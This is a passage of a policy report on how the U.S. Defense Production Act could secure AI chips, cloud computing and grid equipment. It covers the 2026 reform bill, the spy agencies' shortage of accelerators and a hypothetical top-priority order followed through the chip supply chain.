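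These laws cover only supplies for the armed forces and the nuclear weapons program, so the Air Force could probably have used them for its missile order, but the Department of Homeland Security could not have used them for its infrastructure program. The 1948 law also refers to "articles or materials," which describes accelerators much better than rented computing time. A lapse of the Act would therefore weaken the government's claim to data centers more than its claim to chips.

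The government would also lose its section 705 power to make companies report how many accelerators they hold. The liability shield would remain, but it protects companies that follow orders issued under the Act, so a cloud provider that voluntarily prioritized a new government order during a lapse might have to compensate the customers it delayed.

At its usual pace, the Pentagon would have placed about 35,000 rated orders during the six-week lapse in 2025. An agency seeking scarce accelerators could protect itself from a future lapse by placing its order before the Act expired, even if delivery was months away.

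### What H.R. 7688 would change

The House Financial Services Committee approved the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, H.R. 7688, 41–0 on April 15. In June, Representative Warren Davidson of Ohio proposed adding a version of it to the annual defense bill in *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The Congressional Research Service reported in August that nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Republicans no longer have the majority.

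| Subject | Current law | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | December 11, 2026 | September 30, 2031 |
| Test for a priority order | "Necessary or appropriate" for national defense | "Necessary" for national defense |
| Controlling a civilian market | No time limit | One year, plus up to 180 days |
| Executive director for the Act | None | Director of the White House budget office |
| Title III project size that triggers notice to Congress | Over $50 million | Over $100 million |
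| Unspent Title III money the fund can keep each year | $750 million | $2 billion |
| Buying shares in companies | Not mentioned | Government must hold less than 15 percent |
| Maximum fine for violating Title I | $10,000 | $100,000 |

The bill would also restrict some Title I powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The Congressional Research Service describes this as a condition on priority orders in general, and a condition that broad would disrupt the Pentagon's routine use of ratings. But Davidson's bill puts it in section 101(b), which applies only when the government controls a civilian market. Under that wording, the president could ration AI chips across the economy only in such an emergency, but the Army could still place an ordinary rated order for them without one.

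Deleting "or appropriate" could matter more for ordinary orders. A company that suspected officials of using an order to punish it could argue that the contract was useful to the government but not necessary. Courts would probably still largely defer to the president on what is necessary.

The time limit would seriously constrain rationing. The Controlled Materials Plan began on July 1, 1951, so under this rule it would have had to end by late December 1952, before Eisenhower took office. The government might likewise have to stop rationing accelerators before new chip factories added much supply. The amendment does not specify whether a president could make fresh findings and start another year.

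Under the bill, the executive director would run the Defense Production Act Committee, a group of agency heads that now mainly reports on Title I. Congress created the director's job in 2009, but no president ever filled it, and Congress later dropped the requirement. The director would coordinate the use of Title I, and agencies would have to develop a "consistent and unified" priorities system to replace the present six. This could help in an AI emergency, when the government might need chips from one department's system and electricity from another's. The director could also withhold Title III money from agencies that repeatedly failed to submit complete plans.

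The bill would remove the president's power to waive Title III's spending rules in an emergency, but it would also remove the requirement that Congress authorize large purchases and subsidies by law. The government could then start a large chip project after notifying Congress, if it had the money. Even a full $2 billion fund would pay for only a small part of an advanced chip factory.

### The clauses that touch AI

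The bill refers to AI most directly where it would create a Subcommittee on Emerging Technology to study how new technologies affect national defense and how agencies and industry could use them. The subcommittee would choose which technologies to cover after considering six fields, including AI and semiconductors. It would advise the government but have no power to order chips or computing time.

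A less conspicuous clause in Davidson's bill could have a larger effect. It would let agencies "waive or revise relevant regulations" to speed up the purchase of critical technologies under Title I. If the president designated accelerators as critical, an agency might try to shorten the 15 working days a supplier has to answer a DO order, or to waive some of the grounds for refusing one. The Congressional Research Service points out that the bill does not define which regulations are "relevant," so companies could challenge an aggressive reading in court.

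A similar clause covers permits for infrastructure needed "to produce or refine" critical technologies. That wording fits a chip factory well, but a data center uses chips rather than producing them, so its owner would have a harder time claiming the waiver unless the president also designated AI models as a critical technology.

Finally, agencies buying software with money provided under the Act would have to choose standard commercial products where those met their needs and were practical and cost-effective. This would favor buying an AI model as the developer already sells it, but the Pentagon could still pay for a special version if no standard one was suitable.

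### The case for narrowing the Act

Critics of the Act, such as Grabow at Cato, see its use for fuel in 2026 as an example of how far the meaning of "national defense" has stretched. In April, Trump determined that natural gas pipelines, processing and storage were essential to national defense, which made them eligible for Title III support. On October 22, he signed a memorandum letting the defense secretary use purchases and other financial tools to expand petroleum capacity. The memorandum covered everything from exploration to refining but named no projects, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026).

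These actions fit the Act's definition of national defense, which includes energy production, and the armed forces need fuel. But the administration also promised lower fuel prices for ordinary Americans. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026) reported that experts doubted the spending would lower prices.

The choice of projects also raised suspicions of favoritism. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) appeared 12 days before the congressional elections. The latest money was for a natural gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. H.R. 7688 would bar Title III aid to companies in which the president, the vice president, members of the committee or their close relatives own at least 20 percent of any class of shares. The ban would prevent some personal conflicts of interest, but a president could still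 favor projects that helped political allies.

Munitions are a weaker example of overreach, because making weapons is the Act's original purpose. The Pentagon's 2027 request includes $5.6 billion for missile and munitions production, $6.8 billion for critical chemicals and $6.4 billion for strategic materials. The main concern is the size of the request, which is more than twice what Congress has provided for the Act since fiscal 2020.

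Most of these disputes are about spending, but Hegseth's threat against Anthropic gave critics a separate reason to worry about that part of the Act which is not about subsidies. Title I lets the government compel a company to act, and limits on subsidies would not restrict this power.

Congress has also found it hard to stop widening the Act. H.R. 7688 would itself add public health emergencies to the definition of national defense, and a Senate bill, S. 3600, would add housing. Some lawmakers objected to Biden's use of Title III money for clean energy. Other bills would now stop presidents from denying Title III aid to companies because they work in fossil fuels.

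### The case for a stronger tool

Supporters of a stronger Act, including the Hudson Institute and Baker, point to weak coordination and to gaps in how the law handles new technology. The pandemic response is good evidence of weak coordination. FEMA acknowledged that it may not have had enough trained staff to manage the Act, which may have confused other agencies. An official who already knew how each department used its powers could have helped, as could practice exercises like those H.R. 7688 would require.

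The budget director is a debatable choice for the job. The budget office can make agencies cooperate because it influences their funding, but it does not buy weapons or run data centers, so it would need help from people who know which chips can substitute for others and how long it takes to move a computing job. The bill would let outside experts volunteer for a government reserve that could supply some of this knowledge.

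Baker argues that an updated Act could help the government encourage and govern AI. The strongest reason to update it is that officials should not have to work out during an emergency whether a law from 1950 covers cloud computing. Clearer wording would also let companies know in advance what the government can demand.

Congress could satisfy both sides on many points, because better coordination does not require a broader definition of national defense. This may explain the committee's 41–0 vote. Congress faces a harder choice about how much power the government should have over what an AI company sells. Davidson's text keeps the phrase "upon such conditions" in the allocation power, so it would not settle whether a president could remove a developer's restrictions on its model.

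## The spy agencies' shortage of AI chips in 2026

In spring 2026, US spy agencies could not use the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified systems because they lacked the Nvidia chips those versions required. The White House approved a secret request for $9 billion to deal with the shortage. Priority for chips would have solved only part of the problem, because the agencies also lacked data centers that could run them.

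Most public information about the shortage comes from a May 22 New York Times article, which also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*. The article relies on unnamed current and former officials. A White House spokesman complained of "selectively sourced, unverified claims" but did not specifically deny the request.

The shortage affected the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect military networks. Spy agencies use AI to sift through huge amounts of intelligence, for instance to find intercepted messages that analysts overlooked. Congress had to approve the $9 billion, so the administration also began moving $800 million from other purposes to get computing capacity sooner.

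Amazon's plans give a rough idea of what this money could buy. The agencies run their classified AI models mainly on Amazon's cloud, and the company plans to spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity for government customers, according to Converge Digest. At the same cost per megawatt, $9 billion would pay for about 230 megawatts, enough to run very roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators. The $800 million would pay for enough capacity to run about 10,000.

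### Why the agencies ran short

The agencies were short of chips partly because they had not set aside enough money to build data centers for the newest models, which need far more computing power than many experts expected a year or two earlier. Federal agencies start planning a budget about two years before they spend it, while Nvidia typically releases a new chip every year. In 2024, officials planning for 2026 would have had to guess the needs of models that did not exist yet.

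Stopgap budgets may have made it harder to catch up. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes that the military operated under a stopgap budget for all of fiscal 2025, the first time in its history that this had lasted a full year.

The agencies also faced worldwide competition for Nvidia's Grace Blackwell superchip, which joins an ordinary processor (Grace) to Blackwell accelerators. Anthropic was so short of computing capacity that its chatbot had outages, and the company sometimes limited use at peak hours. Even a well-funded agency would have had to compete with buyers like Anthropic.

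Finally, many of the agencies' data centers could not have run the chips. A standard Grace Blackwell rack holds 72 AI chips and draws about 120 kilowatts, roughly ten times as much as a traditional server rack. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so coolant has to flow through plates attached to the chips. An older data center would need new pipes and pumps, and perhaps a larger electricity supply, before it could use many of these racks.

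OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon did not include the NSA, so even with the right chips, the agency would have needed a separate deal to use ChatGPT.

### Why commercial data centers were not a quick substitute

Classified AI has to run on networks that never connect to the public internet, in data centers that are physically separate from commercial ones. To convert a commercial data center, the operator would first have to move other customers' work elsewhere, then secure the building, replace the network connections, check the equipment for tampering and bring in staff with security clearances. Government security officials would have to approve the site before it received any classified data.

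A new Amazon service for defense contractors should cut the time it takes to set up a classified computing environment from months to days, according to Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (2026). But the service only handles work up to the Secret level, and the spy agencies also need Top Secret systems. And because it gives customers faster access to secure sites that Amazon has already built, it would not help if those sites had no Grace Blackwell chips.

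The agencies could do some of their work on unclassified networks, but former intelligence officials warned that this could expose secrets. For example, if an analyst asked a model how to break into a particular foreign system, anyone who saw the request would learn what the agency was targeting.

Agencies with unclassified work could get new AI models more easily. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models came out in July, and federal customers could use them by August through a government-approved cloud service, Defense One (2026) reported.

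### The model that ran on older chips

The NSA worked around the shortage by using a different model, Anthropic's Mythos, which runs more efficiently on the new chips but can also run on the previous generation. Anthropic released Mythos to a small group of users in April. The model is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in the dispute over its contract terms. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, authorized the NSA to keep using an Anthropic model anyway. In May, officials said the company and the government were finalizing a classified contract that would bar the model's use on Americans' data.

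By August, the NSA was using Mythos on an "experimental" basis, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), another New York Times article, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The agency was testing the military's network defenses and looking for weaknesses in networks in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A recently departed senior official said that giving up Mythos would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament."

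This was much faster than building a data center, because it mainly took permission and a contract. But the older chips could do less work with Mythos than new ones, and the NSA still could not run the newest ChatGPT on its classified systems. Its access to Mythos also depended on an exception that the White House could withdraw.

Pentagon officials deny that the military has fallen behind. One told the New York Times that the Defense Department had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. This suggests that the shortage affected some models and networks much more than others. It does not contradict the reports about the spy agencies, because the official may have been talking about unclassified systems, and Gemini may not need the same chips.

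The NSA has since been talking to developers about wider access to their models. ExecutiveGov reports that the agency could use a model on a company's machines or run one in a government-controlled environment. Using a company's machines would reduce the agency's need for its own chips but raise the same worry about exposing secrets.

### What happened to the $9 billion

It is unclear whether Congress has approved the $9 billion, because most of the intelligence budget is secret. The administration requested $81.9 billion in fiscal 2027 for the National Intelligence Program, the spy agencies' main budget. The chip request equals about 11 percent of that, though some of the money could come from other budgets.

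The Senate Intelligence Committee approved its annual bill 14–3 on May 20, two days before the New York Times article. The committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) explains that the amounts the bill authorizes are in a classified schedule with "the legal status of public law." Congress could therefore approve money for the chips without the public seeing the figure.

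In July, the House Intelligence Committee (2026) said its bill would significantly increase funding for accessing and using frontier models. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reports that the unclassified text gives no further details about this funding. In the bill, the committee also objects that the agencies leave a significant amount of spending out of the budget documents they send to Congress, so even the committees might have trouble tracking how the money is spent.

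The annual defense bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), now includes an intelligence authorization act and a section on a study of the Pentagon's semiconductor requirements. But an authorization act only approves spending, and an appropriations act has to provide the money. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still working on a draft of the defense spending bill in mid-November. Under a stopgap law, agencies generally cannot start new projects without special permission.

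Agencies can take a long time to use money after Congress provides it. Nearly a year after Congress passed a large package of one-time defense funding in 2025, the government had committed only half of it, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee.

There is no public count of the Grace Blackwell chips that Amazon and other companies have installed for classified work since May. Amazon's $50 billion expansion was due to begin in 2026. Amazon is also offering intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits to move work to its cloud, and Channel Dive reports that the CIA plans to use them. The credits run through October 2030. They reward agencies for leaving their own data centers, which could increase demand for Amazon's classified machines before the company has added enough chips.

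Some smaller purchases are public. The FBI plans to spend up to $88 million on servers and other AI hardware, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Plans $88M AI Infrastructure Investment* (2026). Military bases could provide more secure sites for data centers, but the House defense spending bill would require scrutiny of data centers proposed there, according to Picon's *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (2026).

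### What a priority rating could have fixed

No public account mentions a rated order for these chips. This is weak evidence that the agencies did not use one, because they rarely announce ratings and the contracts could be classified. They probably had the authority to place rated orders, since the NSA belongs to the Defense Department and the DPAS rules treat the CIA as part of the department too.

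| Cause of the shortage | Could a priority rating have removed it? |
|---|---|
| Too little money in past budgets | No |
| Competition for Grace Blackwell chips | Mostly |
| Too little power and cooling | Only delays in getting equipment |
| Security rules for classified data centers | No |
| No OpenAI contract covering the NSA | Possibly |

A priority rating does not lower the price, so the agencies would still have needed the money. It also could not have made a commercial building secure enough for classified work. The government could have relaxed its security rules, but that would have risked the leaks the rules are meant to prevent.

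Ratings could have helped Amazon get transformers, pumps and other scarce power and cooling equipment sooner. The company would probably have needed separate permission to use ratings for this equipment, and the Energy Department would have had to handle priority for the electricity itself. Workers would still have needed time to install everything.

These delays limit how much a rating on the chips could have achieved. Suppose in May 2026 a classified data center needed 18 months of work on its power and cooling, while chips ordered without a rating took 12 months to arrive. A rating might have cut the wait for chips to four months, but the data center would not have opened earlier. The chips would have sat in storage for 14 months while commercial customers went without them.

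Under the DPAS rules, the agencies should not have asked for delivery that early. They could have placed the order in May 2026 for delivery around the time the data center would be ready. A rating would then have protected them against late delivery.

A rating could have helped sooner if the agencies had ordered something they could use immediately. If their existing data centers had spare power, they could have sought more previous-generation chips to run Mythos. They could also have ordered time on Amazon's commercial machines for unclassified work, such as searching publicly available software for flaws. Neither option would have let them run the newest ChatGPT on secret data.

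The government might have been able to use a rated order to make OpenAI serve the NSA on the company's usual terms, since it already sold its models to the Pentagon. But a contract alone would have achieved little while the NSA lacked the chips to run the models.

Priority would have helped most if a data center was ready except for its chips. Nvidia sells millions of accelerators each year, so the agencies could probably have obtained even 100,000 without rationing the whole market.

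But Amazon would normally buy the chips for its own cloud, so it would probably have needed permission to use the NSA's rating to buy them. Instead, the government could have placed a rated order for the chips itself and had Amazon install them.

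## A top-priority order for AI chips, followed through the supply chain

A DX order would give the government first claim on Nvidia's accelerators, but it would have no legal force over the plants in Taiwan and South Korea that do most of the manufacturing. Nvidia could still fill an order of moderate size with chips that other customers were about to receive. Finding a building with enough power to run them would be harder, so in an emergency the government might do better to claim time in data centers that are already running.

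### A commission's call for a DX rating

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) begins by asking Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, defines AGI as AI that equals or exceeds human abilities in every area of thinking. Under this recommendation, Congress would let the executive branch sign long contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and would direct the secretary of defense to give a DX rating to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem."

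The recommendation includes no legal argument, but one is hardly necessary because Congress can create any authority the program lacks. The secretary or deputy secretary of defense can already approve a DX rating under current rules, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Introduction to the Defense Priorities and Allocations System* (2024).

However, the wording fits the rating system badly. A rating applies to an order for an approved program, but the Commission wanted to rate a whole category of goods. The "ecosystem" could include transformers, cooling pumps and network cables as well as accelerators. If every AI company had DX ratings for all of these, no AI company would have priority over another, much as happened with the top ratings in World War II.

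A DX rating would also add little to a DO rating for accelerators. Commercial orders normally have no rating, so a DO order would already go ahead of them. The higher rating would matter mainly for parts that weapons makers also buy with DO ratings, and it could delay those weapons.

Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios in February 2025 that the program would have to work through contracts with AI companies. He compared it to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program, which also relied on contracts with industry. But the companies would probably need Commerce's permission to use their ratings to buy chips for their own data centers.

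The newsletter Hyperdimensional said the recommendation was probably added late, since the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" seemed to appear nowhere else in the 800-page report. That would help explain why the recommendation includes so little about how the rating would work.

There is no public sign that Congress has created the program or that the Pentagon has given AI a DX rating. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) does not repeat the request in its proposals on chips, quantum computing and manufacturing, though one recommendation on advanced technology is classified.

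### Dodge's plan for a public cloud

*Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (Dodge, 2024) proposes using the Act to buy GPUs, the type of AI chip Nvidia makes, for a government-run cloud. Title III would provide the power and money to buy the chips, and Title I would put the government ahead of other buyers. The cloud would mainly serve government users at first but could later open to outside researchers.

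Under Title III, the president may buy an "industrial resource or a critical technology item" for government use or resale. Dodge argues that GPUs qualify because military AI depends on them and cloud computing is critical infrastructure. When Congress added critical infrastructure to the Act in 2003, the responsible Senate committee relied partly on a 1997 presidential commission, which had specifically included computing equipment and software. Dodge also notes that the Reagan administration used the Act to support research on machine intelligence and microelectronics.

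This is a good case that GPUs matter to national defense. But under Title 50 of the U.S. Code, these purchases must also serve to "create, maintain, protect, expand, or restore domestic industrial base capabilities." Buying finished chips from Asia might not do that, though the government could argue that the cloud would be a new domestic capability. The president can waive the paragraph that contains this requirement, but the same paragraph grants the power to buy. A court might doubt that a president can waive the requirement and keep the power.

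Dodge makes Title I look harder to use than it is by assuming that the president must first make findings on scarcity and civilian hardship. Those findings are required only for controlling a civilian market. An ordinary priority order would instead need an approved defense program, and a cloud for government agencies would fit one more easily than a cloud for the public.

The main obstacle is money. Dodge writes that Nvidia's H100, a leading GPU at the time, cost up to $30,000. At that price, Title III's $50 million limit would allow the government to buy only about 1,700. The president could waive the limit, and Dodge notes that presidents often do.

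A waiver would not add money to the Defense Production Act Fund, which pays for Title III projects. The fund is capped at $750 million, not counting money Congress has provided for the current year. At $30,000 each, $750 million would buy 25,000 H100s, with nothing left for networking or buildings. A larger purchase would need new money from Congress.

Dodge recommended raising both limits or giving GPUs their own exemption. Congress has made exceptions for other goods. It raised the $50 million limit for radiation-resistant electronics to $106 million in 2002 and $200 million in 2003.

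No administration appears to have adopted the plan. Dodge suggested that a president could start by expanding the National AI Research Resource, a pilot program that gives researchers access to AI tools. But in 2024 that program appeared to run on private companies' clouds.

### A hypothetical order for 100,000 accelerators

Suppose that during an emergency, the secretary of defense approves a DX rating for a military AI program. The Air Force then orders from Nvidia 100,000 accelerators of the kind used in Grace Blackwell racks. Assume that the Act is in force and Congress has provided the money.

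At 72 accelerators per rack, the order would fill about 1,390 racks. They would draw about 167 megawatts, or perhaps 200 with cooling. Even at the H100's price, the chips would cost $3 billion, four times the cap on the Defense Production Act Fund. The Air Force would pay from its own budget, as it does for other rated orders.

The times in this table are rough estimates for a company that already has its materials.

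| Step | Does US law bind the firm? | What the rating can change | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Yes | Who gets the chips Nvidia controls | Weeks, if it has finished chips |
| TSMC in Taiwan | No | Nothing directly | 3–5 months |
| TSMC in Arizona | Yes | Which wafers it makes first | 3–5 months |
| Memory makers in South Korea | No | Nothing directly | 4–6 months |
| Micron, a US memory maker | Only its US operations | Who gets the memory they control | 4–6 months |
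| Advanced packaging | Not in Taiwan | Little | 1–2 months |
| Server assembly | Only at US plants and US companies | Which racks come first | 1–2 months |
| New site and power | Yes, for US suppliers | Place in line for equipment | 18 months to several years |

Memory and wafer production can overlap, so making the racks from scratch would take roughly six to ten months.

Nvidia could not accept the order on the condition that TSMC delivered enough wafers, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS)* (2024) prohibits conditional acceptance. If Nvidia accepted and later found that it could deliver only some of the accelerators on time, it would have to deliver those and give a new date for the rest.

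### The foundry

Nvidia's main foundry, TSMC, could ignore the rating at its plants in Taiwan, but the order could succeed without TSMC favoring the Air Force over its other customers. Nvidia already buys a large share of TSMC's advanced capacity, so it could use more of that share for the Air Force's chips and less for chips it had promised to other buyers. The government would need TSMC's help only if it wanted more than Nvidia's share or wanted its wafers sooner.

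TSMC might be able to deliver sooner. Wafers spend much of their time in a chip factory waiting for machines, and foundries can move urgent batches to the front of each queue. This could save weeks, but TSMC would be doing it as a favor or for extra pay.

TSMC would have to comply with a top-priority order in Arizona, because the Bureau of Industry and Security applies the rules to every company located in the United States, including foreign-owned ones. If Nvidia ordered wafers there for the Air Force, it would pass the DX rating on to TSMC, which would have to make those wafers before Apple's or AMD's if necessary to deliver on time.

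This would help only if the Arizona plant already made the right chip. Preparing a factory to make a different advanced chip can take many months, and the government probably could not require it. The Arizona wafers might also have to be packaged in Taiwan, where the rating would no longer be binding.

TSMC also has a sales company in California. Nvidia could try sending that company a rated order for Taiwanese wafers, since it is in the United States. The sales company might have to give the Air Force priority for wafers it controlled, but it could not force its parent to make wafers sooner.

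### Memory and packaging

Each Blackwell accelerator uses eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so the order would need 800,000 stacks. SK Hynix and Samsung make their stacks mainly in South Korea, beyond the reach of US law. Here too, Nvidia could use memory it had already arranged to buy.

Micron is American, but it has made most of its high-bandwidth memory in Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security says foreign subsidiaries of American companies do not have to follow the rating rules. Micron's US headquarters would have to accept a rated order for memory it normally sells, but its Asian factories could treat the order like any other.

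Packaging is the hardest step to move to the United States. TSMC has done most of Nvidia's packaging in Taiwan. Intel has an advanced packaging plant in New Mexico, and Amkor is building one in Arizona, but a factory cannot simply package an accelerator designed for another company's process. Nvidia would have to adapt the design and test the result, which could take longer than waiting for TSMC.

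An emergency involving Taiwan would therefore be the worst case for the Air Force. If a blockade stopped shipments, a DX rating could not bring chips out of Taiwan, and there might be nowhere to package wafers from Arizona. The rating would still apply to accelerators already outside Taiwan and controlled by Nvidia or an American server company.

### What allies have agreed to do

The Department of War uses agreements called security of supply arrangements to request priority abroad. It now lists 18 partner countries, including South Korea, and works with Canada under a separate agreement between the two countries' civilian agencies. Taiwan is still not on the list, and neither is Mexico, where Foxconn assembles AI servers.

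Even in countries on the list, companies can usually decline. Some governments have written codes of conduct under which companies volunteer to make "every reasonable effort" to give American defense orders priority. The Pentagon's list links to codes for seven countries but not for South Korea or Japan. If a company has not signed a code, the Pentagon can ask the defense ministry in the company's country to persuade it to help.

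The agreement with South Korea is also cautiously worded. The two governments "commit intent" to support each other's priority requests, according to Defense and Munitions. South Korea might well help in an emergency because it depends on the United States for its defense. But SK Hynix sells memory to many American companies, so the South Korean government would need to know which ones the Pentagon wanted served first.

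A foreign supplier would also take a legal risk by helping. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the Act's liability shield does not protect a foreign subsidiary that voluntarily honors a rated order, and it presumably would not protect an independent foreign company such as SK Hynix either. If SK Hynix broke a contract to help the Air Force, it might have to pay damages.

TSMC would be free to ignore a US priority rating, but it might be more willing to cooperate if the United States offered something in return. Commerce can authorize a foreign company to place rated orders with American suppliers if the purchase would promote US national defense. For example, TSMC could get spare parts for American chipmaking machines ahead of other factories.

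### What pressure on Nvidia could achieve

An order for 100,000 accelerators would equal less than three weeks of Nvidia's sales. Nvidia could probably fill it within weeks or a few months by redirecting chips that it had finished or was about to receive, so foreign factories could keep working as before.

The chips' location might complicate the order, because many go from packaging plants in Taiwan to server factories in Taiwan or Mexico without first entering the United States. Nvidia could redirect chips it still owned, but it might argue that they belonged to a foreign subsidiary. The rules do not apply to its foreign subsidiaries, so this argument has some legal basis. But it would be risky for Nvidia, because the American parent would have accepted the order and presumably controls where the chips go.

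Once Nvidia has delivered chips to Microsoft or Google, it can no longer redirect them. The government could not easily get them from the new owner either, because hyperscalers do not normally resell chips they buy for their own data centers. It would be easier for the government to claim computing time on those chips.

Redirecting chips would also not increase the total supply. An order for 100,000 chips would delay some customers briefly, but an order for 2 million could take most of a year's output of some chip models. For an order that large, the government would want TSMC and the memory makers to produce more, and it would have to persuade them or pay for new capacity.

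The chips would then go to a server factory. Foxconn and Wistron have plants in Texas, which would have to build the Air Force's racks before other customers' orders if necessary. If those plants were too small, an American company such as Dell might use factories abroad, where giving the racks priority would be voluntary. A shortage of ordinary processors, network switches or cooling parts could also delay the order.

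The government would then need a data center for the finished racks. It could build one, but the chips might be out of date before it opened. Placing a rated order for space in a commercial data center that was almost ready would be quicker. Companies that rent out space with power and cooling would have trouble refusing the order on the grounds that they do not sell such space. The company that had planned to put its own chips there would lose the space.

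### Claiming cloud computing instead

A rated order for cloud computing would avoid most of these steps. The Air Force could order three months' use of 100,000 accelerators from a hyperscaler that already had them running. It might get some of them within days and the rest within weeks, depending on how quickly the provider could move other customers.

How much the order disrupted other customers would depend on the type of work. To train one large model, the Air Force would need most of the accelerators in one place, with very fast connections between them. The few data centers that large may be busy training someone else's model, though the provider could save that model's progress and resume training later. If the Air Force only wanted to run an existing model for many users, the provider could spread the work across several data centers and disrupt each customer less.

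Baker suggested in 2021 that the government could give itself priority access to cloud computing, either generally or in a crisis. The rating rules probably allow this, so the legal doubts are mainly about who must accept the order and how much the government can take.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google already rent out accelerators, so they would have trouble refusing an Air Force order for raw computing time. An AI developer that sold only access to its models could respond that it did not offer that service. A cloud company might also argue that it normally rents out small numbers of accelerators, but this argument would be weak if it had already rented 100,000 to an AI developer.

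The government would have trouble knowing where to send the order if one company owned the building, a second owned the chips, and an AI developer had reserved the chips for years. The building's owner could supply space and power but could not rent out another company's chips, so the order would have to go to the company that sells time on them.

The size and length of the order would matter too. An order for three months on part of a provider's machines would look like an ordinary purchase of services. If the government took nearly all of a provider's capacity for several years, the company could argue that it had effectively lost its business.

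Cloud computing also could not replace the Air Force's own machines for every purpose. Most commercial data centers cannot handle classified work, and the government would have to return the cloud capacity when its order ended. But for unclassified work lasting weeks or months, cloud computing looks like the best option if the government accepts the disruption to current users.

### Allocating data centers that are already running

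Commerce could use allocation to spread the burden across more companies, for example by telling each of the five largest data center operators to reserve 20,000 accelerators for defense work. The government would then not have to find one provider with enough machines. It might also be able to use machines at companies that do not rent them out, such as Meta, which has built its data centers mainly for its own products.

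Baker thinks allocation might suit an emergency such as a war, or an AI "breakout" by another country that gave it a decisive security advantage. The government might then need computing faster than it could negotiate separate orders.

An allocation order could take longer to prepare than a rated order, because Commerce would first have to write a plan and show that priority orders were not enough. Showing this would be difficult for 100,000 accelerators if one or two cloud companies could supply them. An allocation order for more accelerators would be easier to justify but would look more like a seizure.

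The companies could also argue that the government was allocating a service rather than a facility. Even if data centers count as "facilities" under the Act, turning over a building is different from running a complicated computing service for a new customer. Meta might say that the power to allocate a facility does not let the government make Meta's engineers provide a service the company has never sold.

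If a company refused, the dispute would probably end up in federal court. The Act lets district judges enforce its provisions or block violations. Judges would have little recent guidance because, according to Baker, most of the leading cases date from the 1950s. A judge could suspend an allocation order while considering it, which might defeat the order's purpose if the emergency lasted only a few weeks.

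For these reasons, the government would probably do better to start with rated cloud orders. It could reserve allocation for an emergency in which those orders were not enough or most of the available machines belonged to companies that did not rent them out.

### Finding the power

A shortage of electricity could delay the project longer than a shortage of chips. *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI*, a 2025 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, partly funded by OpenAI, concluded that the US power system had "essentially zero" spare capacity for new data centers. It estimated that data centers would need another 40 to 90 gigawatts by 2030.

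The Air Force's 200 megawatts would be a tiny part of that total. An existing site with a strong grid connection might be able to supply it, but a new site could need a substation, high-voltage lines and large transformers, which often take two years or more to arrive.

Under Title I, a rated order could move the Air Force up the line at an American transformer factory, though the United States imports much of this equipment. The Energy Department could also use its Title I priority system to direct electricity to the data center, but only if power lines could carry it there.

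Baker points to another authority in section 101(c), which lets the president use priorities and allocations to maximize domestic energy supplies after making three findings. The government used it to direct energy sales during California's energy crisis of 2000 and 2001. In an emergency, the government might use it to send energy to data centers. But during a regional shortage, such an order could leave less energy for homes and hospitals, so it would be much harder to defend politically than an order for transformers.

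### The April 2026 grid determinations

On April 20, 2026, Trump issued five determinations that let the Energy Department use Title III for energy projects. One, the White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (2026), covers grid equipment such as transformers, power lines, substations and circuit breakers. It finds that American industry cannot supply enough of this equipment in time without help.

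The determination does not mention AI, but data centers need the same equipment. Trump also waived the usual Title III limits, including the $50 million threshold, citing the energy emergency he declared in 2025 and a shortfall that would severely impair national defense. All five determinations contain the waiver, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *President Trump Invokes War Powers, Issues Determinations on Energy Grid* (2026).

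This let the government help pay for new transformer factories, but it did not give any data center priority over other buyers. The law firm Foley & Lardner's *Defense Production Act Determinations Could Reshape Domestic Energy and Infrastructure Strategy* (2026) explains that the determinations do not directly require companies to do anything. An agency would still need a rated order to get a particular transformer sooner.

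The determinations also named no projects, funding or deadlines, according to ENR's *Trump Taps Defense Production Act to Address Grid Equipment, Energy Project Bottlenecks*. By contrast, the Biden administration offered $250 million when it used the Act to expand heat pump production.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play* listed three possible sources of money: whatever remained of the $1 billion that Congress had provided for the Act in 2025, the regular 2027 budget, or a separate budget bill. Congress had also given the Energy Department $375 million for supply chains for grid equipment, though the department could probably use it only for related work such as planning.

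Grid projects had to compete for any money with coal, petroleum, natural gas, and large energy projects in general, which the other determinations covered. Even if the administration pays for a transformer factory, the factory will take years to build, so it would help later data centers more than the Air Force's order.

### A bill to speed up AI data centers

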